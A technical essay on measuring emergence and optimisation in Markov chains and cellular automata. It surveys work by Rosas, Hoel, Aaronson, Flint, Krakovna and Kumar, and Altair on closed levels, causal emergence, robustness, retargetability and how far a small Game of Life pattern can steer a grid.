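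According to the second theorem, causal closure implies computational closure, provided that each label depends only on the base state at that tick. The converse is false, as Rosas and colleagues show with a four-state example. From states 1 and 3, the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4, it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Label 1 and 2 as A, and 3 and 4 as B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the labels look exactly like fair coin tosses. They have one causal state, formed by merging all the causal states of the base, so the level is computationally closed. But it isn't causally closed, because the base state determines the next label and so provides one bit per tick that past labels don't.

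Computational closure can also depend on where the chain starts. Suppose we change b's row in the three-state chain to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The probability of leaving the pair is now 0.3 from a and 0.5 from b, so the chain isn't lumpable in the sense above. But if a and b are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely for as long as the chain is in the pair, and the labels form a Markov chain with an exit probability of 0.4. If the chain starts in a instead, the first exit probability is 0.3, so the labels no longer follow that Markov chain. A chain is weakly lumpable if its labels form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The original chain is strongly lumpable, because its labels form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities from every start.

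By the third theorem, computational closure corresponds to weak lumpability of the ε-machine of X. Informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability, as long as the process is stationary and its causal states can all reach one another without a fixed period. We can therefore look for closed levels by applying existing algorithms for lumping Markov chains to causal states instead of cells. But we need the causal states first, and Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a large ε-machine from data is hard.

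They also attach a condition to the word "causal". We can draw conclusions about interventions from closure only if X describes the whole system. Otherwise, closure is only about prediction. This is less of a problem in a cellular automaton, where we have every cell and can set the grid to any state. But we still have to specify which states we are considering. For example, the glider's record is no longer closed if we allow states with a block in the glider's path.

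### A lattice of closed levels

Rosas and colleagues show that the closed levels of a system, ordered from finest to coarsest, form a lattice. This means any two levels have a nearest common level above and a nearest common level below.

There are five ways to group three states, and four of them are closed in the original chain. One keeps all the states apart, one merges them all, and one merges a with b. The fourth merges a with c, and is closed because both move to b with probability 0.2. Merging b with c is not closed, because b moves to a with probability 0.1 and c moves to a with probability 0.2.

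```
               {a, b, c}
              /         \
     {a, b} {c}         {a, c} {b}
              \         /
             {a} {b} {c}
```

The two middle levels are both exactly closed, and neither is a coarse-graining of the other. The table of probabilities gives no reason to prefer one.

Some closed levels are trivial or redundant. If the base consists of an interesting process and an unrelated series of coin tosses, the tosses are a closed level. If it consists of two copies of one process, each copy is a closed level. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat levels with the same ε-machine as equivalent. The coin tosses are then equivalent to a constant label, and the two copies count as one computation.

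Two elementary rules illustrate the difference between an empty level and one that carries information. Under rule 150, a cell's next state is the sum of its own state and its two neighbours' states, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. On a ring, each cell contributes to three sums, so the ring's parity (whether the number of on cells is odd or even) never changes. Under rule 60, each cell takes the sum of its own state and one neighbour's, so each cell contributes to two sums and the parity is even from the first tick onwards. Parity is therefore closed under both rules, but it preserves one bit of the starting state only under rule 150. On a ring of five cells that starts at random, rule 150 carries five bits from one tick to the next, one of them in the parity and four below it.

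### Counting the molecules of a gas

One of the case studies in *Software in the natural world* is the Ehrenfest model, in which n gas molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each tick, we pick one molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. The base state lists the chamber of every molecule, and the label gives only the number z of molecules in the left-hand chamber. At each tick, z falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same.

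Neither probability depends on which molecules are on the left, so the chain is strongly lumpable, and the count is closed in all three senses. With 40 molecules, more than a trillion base states reduce to 41 values. We can simulate the count exactly without simulating the molecules. Setting the count also gives us as much control over its later values as possible, because choosing which molecules are on the left adds none.

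The count also drifts towards 20 and then fluctuates around it. If 30 of the 40 molecules are on the left, for example, the next move is three times as likely to lower the count as to raise it.

### Effective information

A closed level can be predicted from its own states, but that doesn't show that it adds anything to the level below. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a higher level can add something, because causes and effects may be more strongly connected there. He and two colleagues introduced this idea in 2013 and called it causal emergence.

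They measured the strength of these connections by effective information (EI), which is the mutual information between a system's starting state and its state one tick later, when the system is set to each starting state with equal probability. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, give an example with four states. From any of the first three, the system moves to one of those three with equal probability, and if it starts in the fourth, it stays there.

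If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four results, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four and none in the other, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself, so its effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the higher level has more causal power than the base we derived it from.

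The gain depends on the grouping. Yuan and colleagues also describe a network of four on-off variables with 1.15 bits of effective information. One way of grouping its states raises this to 1.55 bits, while another lowers it to 0.18 bits.

### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to the choice of inputs. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he writes that the higher-level distribution should arise "by marginalizing the micro-distribution", that is, by adding up the probabilities of the base states in each macrostate.

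In the four-state example, equal probabilities for the four base states give the merged state a probability of 3/4 and the other state 1/4. With these inputs, the higher level carries 0.81 bits, the same as the base. Equal probabilities for the two higher-level states correspond to 1/6 for each of the first three base states and 1/2 for the fourth, and with those inputs both levels carry 1 bit. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that merging states never increases mutual information if the inputs stay the same. The whole gain of 0.19 bits therefore comes from changing the inputs between levels.

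Yuan and colleagues defend equal probabilities by arguing that the result then depends only on the system's transition table, not on which data were collected. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, adds that we shouldn't have to weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved to say how strongly the switch controls the bulb. This fairly describes how people run experiments, but it makes the extra causal power a consequence of which interventions we choose to consider at each level, and the base dynamics don't determine that choice.

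### The 2025 revision

Hoel has since revised the theory. The preprint *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) identifies two faults in the original. The original theory relied on effective information, which depends on an assumption about inputs, and it picked out only the best level of a system that might work at several.

The new version starts from two simpler quantities. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows it, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't occur without it. For a whole level with n states, the corresponding quantities are determinism, which is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy, which is high when many states lead to the same few successors:

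determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the next state given the present one) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the next state overall) / log₂ n.

Effective information equals determinism minus degeneracy, multiplied by log₂ n. The revision drops the multiplier. It then follows a path from the base to coarser and coarser levels and credits each level with whatever it adds to the score. In the four-state example, the path can go through a level that merges only states 1 and 2:

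| Level | EI (bits) | Determinism | Degeneracy | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2}, 3, 4 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| {1, 2, 3}, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first merger adds 0.17 and the second adds 0.42. Hoel takes each gain's share of the total and calls the entropy of these shares the system's emergent complexity. It is higher when the gains are spread over more levels. Here it is about 0.87 bits, and the maximum for two steps is 1 bit.

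The revised gain no longer depends on changing the inputs. With the matching probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the higher level scores 0.81 and the base scores 0.41. Both levels transmit 0.81 bits in this example, but the score divides that by 2 bits for the base's four states and by 1 bit for the higher level's two. The higher level therefore uses a larger share of its capacity. It is still debatable whether this is additional causation or only a more economical description.

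*Consilience in Causation* reports causal emergence under more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, of which effective information is the most conservative. The result therefore does not depend on one formula, but it is weaker support than a dozen independent confirmations would be, because the measures are all based on sufficiency and necessity.

Hoel argues that closure alone can't establish that a higher level contributes anything, since it only shows that the level is a valid description. For example, under Rule 150 on a ring of five cells, each of the 32 states has a different successor, so the base already has the maximum score of 1, and the parity adds nothing despite being closed. The same holds for every finite automaton whose steps can be reversed, even one that contains a working computer. Hoel accepts that emergence vanishes under such conditions, but replies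 that they are far removed from most causal models in science. They are not so unusual among cellular automata, however, and a measure that gives zero to every structure in a reversible grid can't be what distinguishes an agent from its surroundings.

### Two errors in an approximate coarse-graining

Most coarse-grainings of interest will be closed only approximately, so we need to know how far they are from exact closure. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to compare several theories of emergence, and it separates two errors.

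The first is a failure of the higher-level law. Let K be one tick of the base dynamics, Φ the map from base states or distributions to their higher-level counterparts, and M the law we propose for the higher level. The closure defect is

ε = the largest value of d(Φ(Kx), M(Φ(x))),

where x ranges over the states or distributions we care about and d measures the distance between two higher-level results. In the altered three-state chain, where the exit probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, a law for the pair has to use a single number. The best choice is 0.25, which is off by 0.05 in either state.

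The second error is failing to recover the base from the label. In the original chain, the closure defect is zero, but we can't tell from the label "pair" whether the chain is in a or b. In the long run, b is the better guess, and it is wrong five times out of twelve.

Liu and Zhang hold that a usable coarse-graining needs both errors to be small. Requiring a small reconstruction error rules out near-empty levels such as the projection of rule 110 to rule 0, which has no closure defect but preserves almost no information about the cells. Applied strictly, however, this requirement would also rule out levels at which we might find agents. For example, we can predict the next move of Dennett's chess-playing pattern without reconstructing its cells from the position on the board.

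Effective information can rise even when the first error is present, so that error has to be checked separately. Suppose state 3 in the four-state example now moves to each of the first three states with probability 0.3 and to state 4 with probability 0.1. Merging the first three states still raises the effective information, from 0.73 bits to 0.89 bits. But the higher-level law gives all three states a 1 in 30 chance of moving to state 4, when the true chance is 1 in 10 from state 3 and zero from the other two. Liu and Zhang note that groupings in the original theory were chosen by maximising effective information, without including this error in the calculation. Later work adds a requirement on accuracy.

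They also conclude that no coarse-graining is best in every respect. An observer has to choose which property the higher level should improve, and which groupings to allow, before using the mathematics to select one.

### Closed levels without goals

We would not find an agent by using any of these measures to search for closed levels, partly because a system may have too many of them. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk on a network of tightly connected communities in which three nested levels are closed: the walker's exact position, its community, and the size of that community.

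The closed process may also be larger than the thing we want to study. An eater's future depends on whether a glider is about to hit it, so a record of the eater alone isn't enough to predict what it will do next. Including the gliders restores closure, but then the closed process is no longer just the eater. The same problem arises for anything that responds to its surroundings.

Closure also doesn't depend on where a process is heading. The number of molecules in the left-hand chamber moves back towards half after a disturbance, whereas flipping one cell under rule 150 changes the parity permanently. Both processes are exactly closed, and the parity gets the higher revised score because its next value is certain.

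A system's success at pursuing a goal can even lower its effective information. A system that goes from every starting state to the same target in one tick would be an ideal optimiser, but its effective information is zero because its final state carries no information about where it started.

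## Optimisation as convergence on a small target

A process can follow a law of its own without moving towards any particular states, so closure alone can't identify an optimiser. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction to a small set of target states, even when disturbed on the way.

The system here includes both the optimiser and whatever it works on. One of Flint's examples is a sealed building site with workers, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the workers rebuild it the next day, and the site still ends up with a house.

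### Flint's examples and measures

Flint also discusses a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves x a little way downhill on the curve (x² − 2)². If we overwrite x while the program is running, it will still converge on the answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result.

The basin is smaller than the set of all numbers the computer can represent, which is how Flint's essay describes it. In the essay's code, a guess of −1 leads to −√2, a guess of 0 stops the program at once, and a guess of 100 produces larger and larger numbers.

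Some systems don't qualify as optimisers. A satellite knocked into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water starts inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A water molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. The universe moves towards disorder, but nearly all its possible states are disordered, so that target isn't small either.

Flint compares optimising systems on three measures:

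- Robustness is the range of disturbances, in kind and in size, that the system can absorb. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier stops it. A robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust.
- Duality is the extent to which we can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate. A growing tree is an optimising system too, but no part of it does the growing to the rest.
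- Retargetability is whether a very small change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else. To change the shape of a tree's leaves, we would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

### Placing a pattern in a context

To test an eater's robustness, we need to know what it would do in different surroundings. But Life is deterministic and doesn't divide the grid into an eater and its surroundings. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) therefore defines an operation that puts a pattern into a new setting.

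They represent the supposed agent by a pattern p with finitely many on cells, and its surroundings by a context c, which is any state of the infinite grid. A mask m marks the cells that p supplies. The combined starting state, called the instantiation of p in c, is

c<sub>m</sub>(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if the mask includes cell (i, j), and c(i, j) otherwise.

By default, the mask consists of the pattern's on cells and all their neighbours. For a block, this is a 4 by 4 square centred on the block. After the first tick, the mask is no longer used and the grid evolves under Conway's rule.

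The border of off cells doesn't protect the pattern for long. Here the context contains a single on cell just outside the mask of a block:

```
Tick 0      Tick 1      Tick 2

. # . .     . . . .     . . . .
. . . .     . # # .     . # # .
. # # .     . # # .     # . . #
. # # .     . # # .     . # # .
```

The result at tick 2 is another stable pattern, known as a beehive, and the block never comes back.

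A target is a set of grid states, which Krakovna and Kumar call a property and which is a macrostate in the terms used here. A run achieves the target P if it is in P at some tick, and fixes P if from some tick onwards it is always in P. The other definitions build on these:

- The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from p in c achieves P.
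- The basin of attraction of p and P is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P.
- The minimal property of p within C is the smallest P for which p is robust within C.
- The pattern p is retargetable for a set of targets if there is one set of contexts C such that, for each target, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for that target within C.

In this scheme, a disturbance has to come from the context. To hit an eater after 400 ticks, for example, we place a glider at the right distance. This keeps the experimenter out of the grid, but it excludes some disturbances. If we turn off one cell of a block by hand, the block repairs itself in one tick, but that recovery doesn't count towards its robustness because the mask covers the whole block. No context can produce a Garden of Eden at a later tick either, because such a state has no predecessor.

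### The eater, the glider, the gun and the Turing machine

Krakovna and Kumar apply the definitions to several patterns. The targets and contexts are as follows.

| Pattern | Contexts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Eater | Gliders heading for the eater, and nothing else | The eater alone on the grid |
| Glider | The empty grid | The same glider, in any position |
| Glider gun | Stable patterns clear of the gun and its lines of fire | A glider in a chosen quarter of the grid |
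| Turing machine computing f | Stable patterns clear of the machine | f(x) on the output tape |

They count the eater as an optimising system, like the ball in the valley, because the grid always returns to the same state as long as the gliders arrive on a suitable path and not too close together. They don't count the glider because, like the satellite, it doesn't return to its old course if a collision redirects it. They also imagine a mobile eater that would seek out other patterns to consume and would be more robust than the ordinary one.

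The gun and the Turing machine illustrate retargetability. Rotating the gun sends its gliders into a different quarter of the grid. The rotation changes dozens of cells, but it is small in the sense that it has a short description. Writing a different input x on the Turing machine's tape is a small change by any reasonable measure.

However, a lone glider passes the same test as the gun. Flipping two cells turns a south-east glider into a south-west one:

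```
South-east     South-west

. # .          . # .
. . #          # . .
# # #          # # #
```

Similar changes of at most six cells send the glider to either of the other quarters, and it always arrives if the stable patterns in the context are out of its path. The glider is therefore retargetable for the same set of targets as the gun, and with smaller changes than the gun needs, although it isn't supposed to be an optimising system.

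The problem comes partly from the contexts. In the examples of the gun and the Turing machine, everything else in each context is placed where it can't interfere with the machine. This makes robustness too easy to achieve, unless the definition also accounts for how much the contexts disturb the pattern.

### Measuring the target and the basin

A system looks more like an optimiser when its set of contexts is larger and its target is smaller. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure these sizes, because they found no clearly correct definition.

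Counting states doesn't work well on an infinite grid. "A glider in the north-east quarter" is a narrower target than "a glider anywhere", but both sets are infinite and mathematically the same size. A reader of their post suggested treating all grid states as equally likely and measuring a target's size by the logarithm of the number of states in it. On a finite grid, however, every single-state target then has a size of zero bits, whether the state is an eater alone, a block alone or a random mess.

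Krakovna and Kumar also consider the number of on cells, the area they occupy, and the length of the shortest description. These measures can disagree with a count of states. "Any stable pattern" is a short description of an infinite set, while a target of one random-looking state can take thousands of bits to describe.

They noticed the second difficulty after publishing. They had listed the empty grid as an optimising system, since scattered lone cells die and leave it empty again. Then they realised that the same is true of any finite pattern with empty space around it, because the pattern is robust to every arrangement of cells that would die out anyway. Every finite pattern is therefore an optimising system, so they withdrew the example.

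A rough count shows how badly this distorts the comparison. Suppose a block has twelve places around it, well apart from it and from each other, where a lone cell may be on or off. That gives 2¹² = 4,096 contexts, all of which end with the block alone. Now suppose an eater faces a single glider somewhere along a path of 1,000 diagonal steps. The glider takes four ticks per step, so there are 4,000 contexts, all of which end with the eater alone. About 12 bits of variation disappear in both cases, but the block has done nothing, and we could raise its total as far as we like by adding more places.

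Another reader proposed treating the block and the lone cells as two independent systems, since the cells die before they can affect the block. This gets the facts right, but it means that to assess a pattern we have to check both whether the target comes about and whether the pattern contributed to it.

### Bits of optimisation

The usual way to measure optimisation in bits comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, develops it for systems that move from state to state. We first rank the states from worst to best and give each a probability that reflects our expectations. The optimisation of a state x is then

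−log₂ (total probability of all states that rank at least as high as x).

With eight equally likely states and no ties, the best state scores 3 bits, the second-best 2 and the worst 0. Each additional bit means a result at least that good was half as likely.

We have to supply both the ranking and the probabilities, so we can't use the measure to find out what a system is optimising for, and its result depends on what we expected. Altair accepts this and points out that probes collecting at the bottom of a crater are remarkable only in comparison with other landscapes, because someone who knew the crater was there would expect them to end up there.

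Critics in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* object that, by this standard, nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. The reply is that the measure is meant to capture how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. That is coherent, but in an automaton it is unclear what "no optimiser present" means, because the rule stays the same whatever pattern we put in the grid.

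*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, not just their order. One candidate compares every outcome with the worst one, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens can then make the measure as low as we like. A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, presents evidence against the hope for a general theory of optimisation modelled on information theory.

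### Ten cells under rule 128

A ring of ten cells has 1,024 states. Under rule 128, if even one cell is off, the off region grows by one cell at each end per tick, and within five ticks it covers the ring.

| Tick | Starting states that are now all off | Different states still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 443 | 122 |
| 2 | 863 | 52 |
| 3 | 983 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,013 | 12 |
| 5 | 1,023 | 2 |

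The only exception is the all-on state, which never changes. The other 1,023 states all end up all off, a reduction of about 10 bits. If we rank states by how many cells are off and treat all 1,024 as equally likely, the all-off state also scores 10 bits on Altair's measure. Once the ring is all off, it recovers from any disturbance short of turning on all ten cells. So the ring has a broad basin and a single target state, and it is very robust, but nothing in it seems to be an agent.

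Rule 0 does even better, sending all 1,024 states to the target in one tick and returning there after any disturbance. By these measures, a rule that allows no lasting activity is therefore the best possible optimiser.

In *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, Altair accepts that attractors are optimisers, though boring ones, and reserves the word "agent" for a more interesting class. This is consistent, but we still need a further condition to separate agents from rings that go blank.

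Requiring duality would exclude rule 128, since no part of the ring optimises the rest, but it would also exclude the tree. Requiring retargetability looks more promising. The only other attractor is the all-on state, which the ring reaches only if it starts there, so changing the starting cells cannot give the ring a different target that it reaches from many states.

The trouble is that rule 140, which shortens each run of on cells to its left-hand cell, passes. Take a ring of ten cells with cell 10 off, and let cells 1 to 5 be the pattern and cells 6 to 9 the context. Choose a cell k from 1 to 5, and turn on every cell of the pattern from k rightwards:

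```
              Pattern      Context    Cell 10

Start, k = 2  . # # # #    # # . #    .
End           . # . . .    . . . #    .
```

In all 16 settings of the context, cell k ends up as the only cell on within the pattern. Turning off cell k at the start moves the target one place to the right. The pattern is therefore robust for any of five targets across the same 16 contexts, and changing one cell switches it from one target to the next. However, the run only shrinks, and cell k was on from the start.

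A better condition is that some part of the system affects whether its surroundings reach the target. A single cell of the rule 128 ring rarely does. The ring always ends all off if that cell starts off, and still does for 511 of the 512 settings of the other cells if it starts on. An eater makes a difference every time, because without it a lone glider would carry on for ever. Lone cells die without the eater's help, so their deaths don't count towards the condition, which also solves the empty-grid problem. Because the condition is about the surroundings, the run under rule 140 can't meet it merely by leaving part of itself behind.

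The eater still isn't much of an agent. It removes gliders as a drain removes water, and only if they come along the right path. Krakovna and Kumar ask whether there are classes of contexts in which a pattern would need something like perception to be robust. The eater's contexts don't require it, and a harder test would have to measure how much of the grid a pattern can control.

### Can a pattern be both robust and retargetable?

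Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability are in tension. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, something in the context might make that change. Their Turing machine, for example, isn't robust to contexts that alter its input.

Suppose a system has two settings that lead to different targets with no states in common, and that it never leaves a target once it arrives. Suppose also that from each setting the system still reaches the right target after any change of up to r cells. Then the settings must differ in at least 2r + 1 cells. If they differed in 2r or fewer, we could change about half of those cells in one setting and get a state within r cells of both. That state would have to end up in both targets, which is impossible because the rule is deterministic.

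Error-correcting codes use the same principle. If a system stores three copies of a bit and reads the majority value, the bit is protected against one error, but changing it cleanly means changing all three copies. Likewise, in Flint's examples, changing only a few memory cells retargets the robot, so a small fault can do it by accident, whereas a tree holds its DNA in every cell and is hard to retarget by accident or on purpose.

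The limit isn't very severe, since a system can resist every disturbance of up to 1,000 cells and still switch targets after a change of 2,001 cells, which is tiny on a grid of billions. It also applies only to disturbances that can reach the setting. Under rule 140, the setting is at the left-hand end of the run and the disturbances come from the right, so the system can be robust to all 16 contexts without becoming less retargetable. If we let the context turn on cell 10, this protection fails for k = 1, because cell 1 is no longer the left-hand end of its run. Robustness and retargetability are therefore in tension, but this mainly means that a retargetable agent has to protect whatever stores its target.

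### Reversible rules

Rule 128 takes 1,023 starting states to a single final state, so the starting state can't be recovered from the final one. A reversible automaton can't do this, because no two of its states have the same successor. On a finite grid, its rule therefore only rearranges the states. If every state in a set A is in a set B after t ticks, B must contain at least as many states as A, so a broad basin can't fit into a smaller target.

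Every trajectory on the finite grid is also a closed cycle, so the distinction between achieving a target and fixing it matters. A trajectory on a cycle of 1,000 states achieves any one of them from any other, but leaves it at the next tick. To fix a target, a trajectory must keep its whole cycle inside the target, which means it started there.

*Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (Altair, 2022) recommends studying reversible rules because the laws of physics appear to be reversible, while objects in Life are fragile and often vanish without trace. In the discussion of the post, Altair adds that no long-term optimisation is possible in a finite reversible world, because the system visits every reachable state equally often. A reader objected that an optimiser might still choose the initial state and so determine which cycle the world follows. In that case, the optimisation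 lies in the choice of initial state, since the system itself doesn't converge on anything.

On an infinite grid, a trajectory need not repeat, but reversibility still rules out the eater. An eater alone on the grid is its own predecessor. If a meal ended with the eater alone, that state would have a second predecessor, which a reversible rule doesn't allow. Altair similarly argues that if two moving patterns collide, some on cells must eventually leave the area around the collision. Otherwise, the area would have only finitely many possible states, so one would have to repeat. Running the rule backwards from the repeated state would then keep the patterns in the area for ever, although they came from outside it.

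Part of the grid can still converge if the lost detail goes somewhere else. Under rule 170, each cell copies its right-hand neighbour, so the whole row shifts left. On a ring of ten cells, start with cells 4 to 10 off and cells 1 to 3 in any of their eight settings:

```
           Cells 1–3    Cells 4–7    Cells 8–10

Tick 0       x y z      . . . .        . . .
Tick 3       . . .      . . . .        x y z
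Tick 10      x y z      . . . .        . . .
```

By tick 3, cells 1 to 3 are off whatever their original settings, a contraction of 3 bits. The ring as a whole still has eight possible states, because x, y and z are now in cells 8 to 10. They start to re-enter cells 1 to 3 at tick 8, so the region's convergence is temporary. It also requires a supply of off cells to replace the region's contents. Real systems have similar needs. Flint acknowledges that every sealed system eventually runs down, and suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only about convergence up to a time T.

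A system can also converge on a macrostate that contains very many base states. In the Ehrenfest model with 40 gas molecules, the number on the left usually ends up between 15 and 25. This range covers 11 of the 41 possible values but about 92 per cent of the ways to arrange the molecules. Whether the target is small therefore depends on whether we count values or arrangements, which is the same problem of size as before.

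Rule 128 shows that contraction of the whole grid is not enough for agency. Contraction is not necessary either. The billiard-ball computer, one of the automata Altair recommends, is reversible, so the number of possible grid states never falls, but it can carry out computations. If a computation can make an agent, this grid could contain one.

### Finding the target instead of assuming it

We have to name a target before we can ask whether a pattern is robust. The minimal property seems to avoid this, since we supply only the pattern and the contexts and then look for the smallest target. Krakovna and Kumar compare this smallest target to a behavioural objective, the goal a system appears to have based on what it does in a range of situations.

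This works in simple cases. If we start the rule 128 ring from each of the 1,023 states with at least one off cell, the smallest set of states that every run reaches contains only the all-off state, and we didn't need to guess it.

The eater is less straightforward. Suppose that every context contains one glider on the same path, at various distances. Each run ends with the eater alone, but first passes through the state in which the glider is about to hit. Both targets contain one state and every run reaches both, so counting states can't distinguish the goal of being alone from the goal of having a glider next to the eater. Requiring the run to stay in the target once it gets there rules out the second goal, as does adding the empty grid to the contexts.

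So the answer depends on the contexts we choose. If we add gliders on paths that destroy the eater, the minimal property has to include the wreckage. If the contexts contain only lone cells that soon die, the method assigns a block the goal of being alone on the grid. The method will also always find a target, whether or not the system was pursuing anything, because every run on a finite grid ends in some attractor.

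Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, addresses the worry that we could call any final state the target. The draft compares this to a coin landing heads twenty times in a row. A fair coin is just as likely to produce any other particular sequence (about one in a million). But "this coin always lands heads" is a simple rival explanation, whereas a coin that always produces one particular jumble of heads and tails would be a very contrived explanation. Similarly, we should suspect an optimiser when a system reaches a state with a short description, because such states would rarely come about by chance.

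This is a good reason to reject targets we made up to fit the outcome. But it doesn't separate agents from simple attractors, because an empty grid has about the shortest description possible and rule 0 always produces one. Altair proposes two further tests: whether the process still pursues the same target in other environments, and whether it contains a stored criterion, sensors and a means of acting on what they detect. The first again requires a choice of environments. Both require us to know which cells belong to the optimiser, and so does the minimal property, since we have to supply the pattern p before we can ask what it is aiming at.

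## How far a small pattern can steer the whole grid

Flint has also posed a problem in which we have to identify the cells we control just once, at the start. After that, we don't have to work out where the pattern is, what it senses or what counts as one of its actions. We judge the pattern only by what the grid eventually looks like.

### The control question

Suppose a Life grid has 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. We choose the starting state of a square in the top left corner, 10²⁰ cells on a side. Coin tosses set all the other cells, and we can't see the results before we choose. Can we set up the corner so that after 10⁶⁰ ticks the whole grid looks like a smiley face?

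The corner contains only one in every 10²⁰ of the grid's cells. Time is less of a problem, because a glider could cross the grid from corner to corner more than 10²⁹ times before the deadline.

Readers soon pointed out that no corner pattern can work for every background. Suppose the opposite corner contains the same pattern turned through 180 degrees, and the rest of the grid is empty. Conway's rule treats all directions alike, so the grid will always keep this symmetry, which a smiley face lacks. Similarly, if one pattern produces a smile and another a frown, they can't both succeed on a grid that contains them both. Flint therefore asks only for success on most backgrounds and suggests 99 per cent, although in an appendix to the same essay 1 per cent is enough.

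Rival patterns are so rare on this grid that they don't make the higher figure unreasonable. A particular pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any given place, so a random grid of A cells probably contains it only if n is below about log₂ A. For a grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, that limit is about 199 cells, roughly a 14 by 14 square, which leaves very little room for a competing machine. By the same estimate, a machine that needed a billion cells would appear by chance only on a grid of about 2^1,000,000,000 cells. Conway's intelligent animals would need a grid of roughly that size.

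The choice of picture must also be restricted, because some patterns can't be built. A Garden of Eden has no predecessor, and some patterns that do have predecessors can't be built either. The programming wiki Esolang lists a 22 by 28 pattern, found in 2022, that must already appear in any state that leads to it, so it can only exist if it was on the grid from the start. Flint avoids these cases by asking for a resemblance instead of an exact match.

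Even so, most pictures can't be produced. For any one background, the corner's 2^(10⁴⁰) settings lead to at most that many final states, out of 2^(10⁶⁰). If we accept a result with up to a tenth of its cells wrong, each final state matches about 2^(0.47 × 10⁶⁰) pictures, where 0.47 is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. All the corner's settings together still match only a vanishing fraction of the possible pictures. Flint therefore also requires the picture to have a short description, as a smiley face does. Under a reversible rule, with the same tolerance, the answer would be no even for the face, because such a rule can't take so many backgrounds to the much smaller set of states that resemble it.

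### The AI hypothesis

Flint suggests that we might succeed by building an AI in the corner. Life can run any program, so the corner could contain a computer that detects debris, works out how to deal with it and draws the face. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that gains control of a region much larger than itself does so through recognisably AI-like perception, cognition and action. We can reconstruct the argument for it in four steps.

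1. Control means being able to arrange the larger region into any simple shape. A supernova affects a huge region, but it doesn't have this ability.
2. Nobody can prepare the pattern for the exact debris it will meet, and a single stray cell is enough to wreck most Life machines. The pattern therefore has to detect what is there.
3. Debris comes in too many arrangements for the pattern to store a response to each, so it has to work out what to do.
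4. It then has to act far from where it started, by moving, building or copying itself.

The third step is the most doubtful. A hobbyist who had experimented with clearing debris in Life objected that a random grid soon settles into "ash", small scattered patterns that stand still or repeat. Ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a method that clears one patch should clear the rest. Finding that method might take great intelligence, but the designer can supply that intelligence, so the corner would need only the finished method and enough of a computer to track which part of the face goes where. If ash can't be cleared at all, reasoning inside the grid won't help.

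Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly on the largest scale, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like AI. If an unintelligent pattern can rearrange the whole grid in Life, we should ask what makes Life different. Flint added that if unintelligent machines can do the same in our universe, they deserve more study than intelligence does, because what matters is the capacity to direct the future.

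The objection is stronger than the reply. Flint's comparison rests on an intuition about devices nobody has built, and the last point leaves open the possibility that the hypothesis is false. Another reader pointed out that trees and bacteria started small and reshaped the Earth. Flint accepted them as examples of the same phenomenon and had considered writing "life-like" instead of "AI-like". Including them makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but only by dropping most of what people usually mean by cognition.

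Another reader suggested changing the background so that the pattern would have to learn. In Flint's version, the designer knows both the rule and the statistics of the debris. The reader's alternative is to have a randomly chosen program generate the background, with short programs more likely than long ones. This would be a better test of the third step, because the background could contain almost any kind of regularity and the designer couldn't tune a clearing method to it in advance.

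### Clearing the debris

Long before Flint's essay, Life hobbyists were working on whether a fixed method could clear ordinary ash. Callahan and Howell (1994) discussed a procedure, devised by Callahan, for clearing a field that contains only widely spaced blocks. If no diagonal touches more than k blocks, k groups of three gliders are enough to clear the lowest diagonal. This extends the empty region by one diagonal, and the sweep can start again from there. The procedure does not detect where the blocks are. Callahan did not work out the machinery that would fire the gliders.

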